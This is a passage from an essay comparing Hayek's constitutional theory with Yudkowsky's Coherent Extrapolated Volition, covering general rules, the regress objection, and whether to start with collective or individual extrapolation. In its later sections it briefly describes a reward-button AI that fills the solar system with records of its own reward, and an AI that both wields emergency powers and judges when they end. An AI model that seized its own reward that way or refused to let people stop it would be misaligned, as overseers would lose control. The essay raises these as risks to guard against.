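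It is also hard to say which rules are general. The basic clause of Hayek's constitution would let government coerce people only under rules meant for an unknown number of future cases. It would exclude any rule that lawmakers know will mainly affect particular people or groups. Gray's essay for the Online Library of Liberty reports that the historian Ronald Hamowy objected to an earlier version of this idea. Hamowy argued that a law can single people out without naming them, because a lawmaker can always find a description that fits only them. Gray replies that a proper test also requires that lawmakers be willing to live under the rule in the other person's position, and that the rule not favour anyone's tastes or ideal of life.

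Hayek's own constitution might fail Gray's test. He thought it worth reconsidering whether civil servants, old-age pensioners and the unemployed should vote for the Governmental Assembly, since they would be voting on how much other people should pay them. Everyone would know whom such a rule excluded, even though it named no individuals.

A capable AI would make this problem worse. Choosing a rule differs from choosing a result mainly because people can't foresee what the rule will produce. A designer whose AI predicts votes accurately could test every counting method in advance and adopt the one that gets the road built, designing the result while formally choosing only a rule. Yudkowsky guards against this by limiting how many times programmers may inspect CEV's answer and try again. Designers could also let the people who stand to lose take part in choosing the procedure.

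### The libertarian's question

Yudkowsky accepted the first step of the regress objection. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," he wrote, and he expected the programmers' choices to make huge differences. To choose fairly, he asked what advice he would give to programmers whose aims he hated. He imagined members of al-Qaeda who are building such an AI, are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes, and ask what they would tell an atheist American Jew with the same job. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless, but they could tell him not to trust his present opinions and to consult the whole world. Yudkowsky proposed to follow that advice himself. He also said he would delete a person's own name from any advice before reading it.

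This is close to Gray's test, and Hamowy's objection applies to it too. In Yudkowsky's story, the terrorists recommend extrapolating people's wishes fairly far, because they expect everyone to see the light of Islam if the process goes on long enough. They choose a seemingly neutral technical setting for the result they expect it to produce.

Christian Rovner, who sent in questions about the proposal, was uneasy because CEV might let a majority coerce a minority. Yudkowsky replied that Rovner wanted certain rights to hold whatever anyone thought of them, but an AI could learn about such rights only from the people who believed in them. He asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him if he didn't share it. Rovner answered that it should have power only over that minority, and concluded that he must be "a pure libertarian", someone who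 thinks nobody should impose their will on others. He protested that he was not imposing his libertarianism on anyone, and Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose it on humankind.

Yudkowsky's answer is only half convincing. Programmers who built libertarianism into the AI would be deciding for everyone, including people who want to live under common laws. But programmers who built in a collective decision would also be deciding for everyone, as he had already admitted, so he needs another reason to prefer starting with one.

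He refused to include a Bill of Rights because he expected to get it wrong. He thought that if he wrote down ten rights, at least three would be mistaken. At that rate, if the mistakes were independent, his chance of getting all ten right would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. He guessed that the procedure that replaced his would contain a Bill of Rights, and that people would then say he should never have left those rights to a vote.

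Hayek also left a list of rights out of his constitution. He thought nobody could list every freedom that deserved protection, and that new technology might make other freedoms more important than the traditional ones. Instead he included the basic clause, which limits what any majority may do. Yudkowsky's starting procedure contains no such limit, although a Last Judge might stop it before it begins. A strong enough majority of extrapolated wishes would therefore be what Hayek called a sovereign, an unlimited power that he thought had no place in any constitution.

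### A one-way door

Yudkowsky's main reason for starting with a collective procedure was that people could later leave it, because the procedure can decide to give each person control of her own affairs. If the AI instead starts by serving each person's wishes separately, nobody can change the rules for everyone, so any mistake the programmers make about how people may affect one another becomes permanent.

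He gave the example of a six-month-old. An AI that extrapolated only her own wishes might never let her become an adult, because her parents expect her to grow up but she doesn't. He told Rovner that he would have recommended starting with individual extrapolation if it could later be changed to collective extrapolation but not the reverse.

The strength of this argument depends on how likely people are to get out. Let r be the chance that individual control is the right arrangement, and q the chance that a collective procedure would switch to it if it were right. Assume that the procedure never switches by mistake. The collective start then ends in the wrong arrangement with probability r(1 − q), and the individual start does so with probability 1 − r. The collective start is safer when

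r < 1 / (2 − q)

If the procedure would certainly switch when it should, the collective start can't do worse than the individual start. If it has an even chance of switching, a person should prefer the collective start unless she is more than two-thirds sure that individual control is right. If it would never switch, the threshold falls to one half, and the one-way argument gives no extra reason to start collectively. A libertarian may think that being stuck under other people's rule is far worse than being stuck apart. If she thinks it is five times as bad and the chance of switching is even, she should prefer the individual start once she is more than 29 per cent sure that individual control is right.

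Yudkowsky's paper gives reasons to fear that q is low. People would have to vote away their power over others. He imagined that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent, who could not then vote themselves back in. He also noticed that compromise is hard to abolish if people must compromise on how to abolish it. His remedy was to let a strong enough majority rewrite the procedure, but that would make it easier to exclude a minority. He also thought that the later Bill of Rights might bind every future procedure, even if people changed their minds.

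People who control their own affairs can still create some collective rules, for example by agreeing to found a town with common laws. They can't bind anyone who refuses to join. A libertarian wants this limit, but Yudkowsky thought it would prevent people from ever correcting a mistake in the rules that bind everyone.

Sandefur finds a similar problem in Hayek's hope that people will discover better rules by living under different ones. Sandefur imagines a city of walled communities, some of which beat children or oppress minorities. Competition between them might eventually improve the rules, but only if people can leave, and some communities may refuse to let them. Everyone would therefore need a right to leave, and he argues that such a principle can't come from the competition itself. Programmers could build a similar right into CEV, so that a minority could withdraw from the collective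 decision. This would answer much of Rovner's worry, but Yudkowsky thought programmers shouldn't write in rights of this kind.

### Choosing nothing

A capable system will pursue something even if its designers, troubled by all this, choose no target for it. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, people train an AI by pressing a reward button when the AI pleases them, and it goes on to fill the solar system with ever larger records of its own reward. Nobody chose that aim, but the builders would be as responsible for it as a driver who lets go of the wheel is for where the car ends up.

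Designers could instead let each user set the system's aims. That would also be a decision about whose wishes count, because it would give weight to users' wishes and none to those of other people the system affects.

The only way to avoid choosing a target is not to build the system. Yudkowsky thought programmers could always stop before setting the AI irrevocably in motion, leaving humanity no worse off than before. This holds as long as nobody else builds one. He expected others to try as computing power grew, so one team's refusal might leave the choice to a less careful team. All potential builders could agree to refuse, but they would need rules about who must sign, how to settle disputes and when the agreement ends.

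The regress objection therefore applies to every option, including doing nothing, so it can't be a reason to prefer one over another. Someone who rejects the residents' meeting because somebody designed it would have to reject a utility function for the same reason. Designers' choices can still be more or less modest, depending on how much they fix, whether others can undo them, and how many alternatives they leave open.

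### Modest frameworks

A procedure is modest in scope if people who want different things can use it and it governs only matters they need to settle together. The residents' meeting decides about one road, whereas a utility function ranks every possible future. Hayek's constitution is somewhere in between. Its basic clause limits only the use of force, but the clubs would shape whom people meet from the age of 18. Even a short rule can have a wide scope, as "count only citizens" did in Athens, where it excluded every slave.

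Hayek's rules for emergencies suggest how to keep a framework reversible. He wrote that governments have always used emergencies to justify removing safeguards, and that whoever holds emergency powers can easily make the emergency last. In his proposed constitution, the assembly that declares an emergency therefore has to hand over its normal powers and keep only the right to take back what it has granted. Yudkowsky defends CEV as emergency aid that would give humanity time to grow up, but in his plan the same AI would act in the emergency and judge when it was over. A more modest plan would give that judgement to people who could end the AI's powers but not direct it. It would also need an AI that lets people stop it. The Last Judge doesn't fill this role, because he decides only once, before the AI starts.

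The number of rival procedures matters because people often recognise a bad rule by seeing a better one elsewhere. If a town meeting makes foolish decisions, residents can look at the next town and copy its rules, or move there. People under a single worldwide procedure would have nothing to compare it with and nowhere to go. They would have to notice its mistakes by imagining something better, an ability Hayek thought constructivists overrated.

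Rivals can also fight, and Yudkowsky wanted a single procedure that included everybody, partly so that people would have no reason to fight over the first AI. Several powerful systems with different aims would need at least a rule against attacking one another, and the people living under them would need a right to leave. Those two rules would have to apply everywhere, so no other rules would compete with them. Somebody would still have to design the rules, but people who disagreed about nearly everything else could check whether the systems obeyed them.
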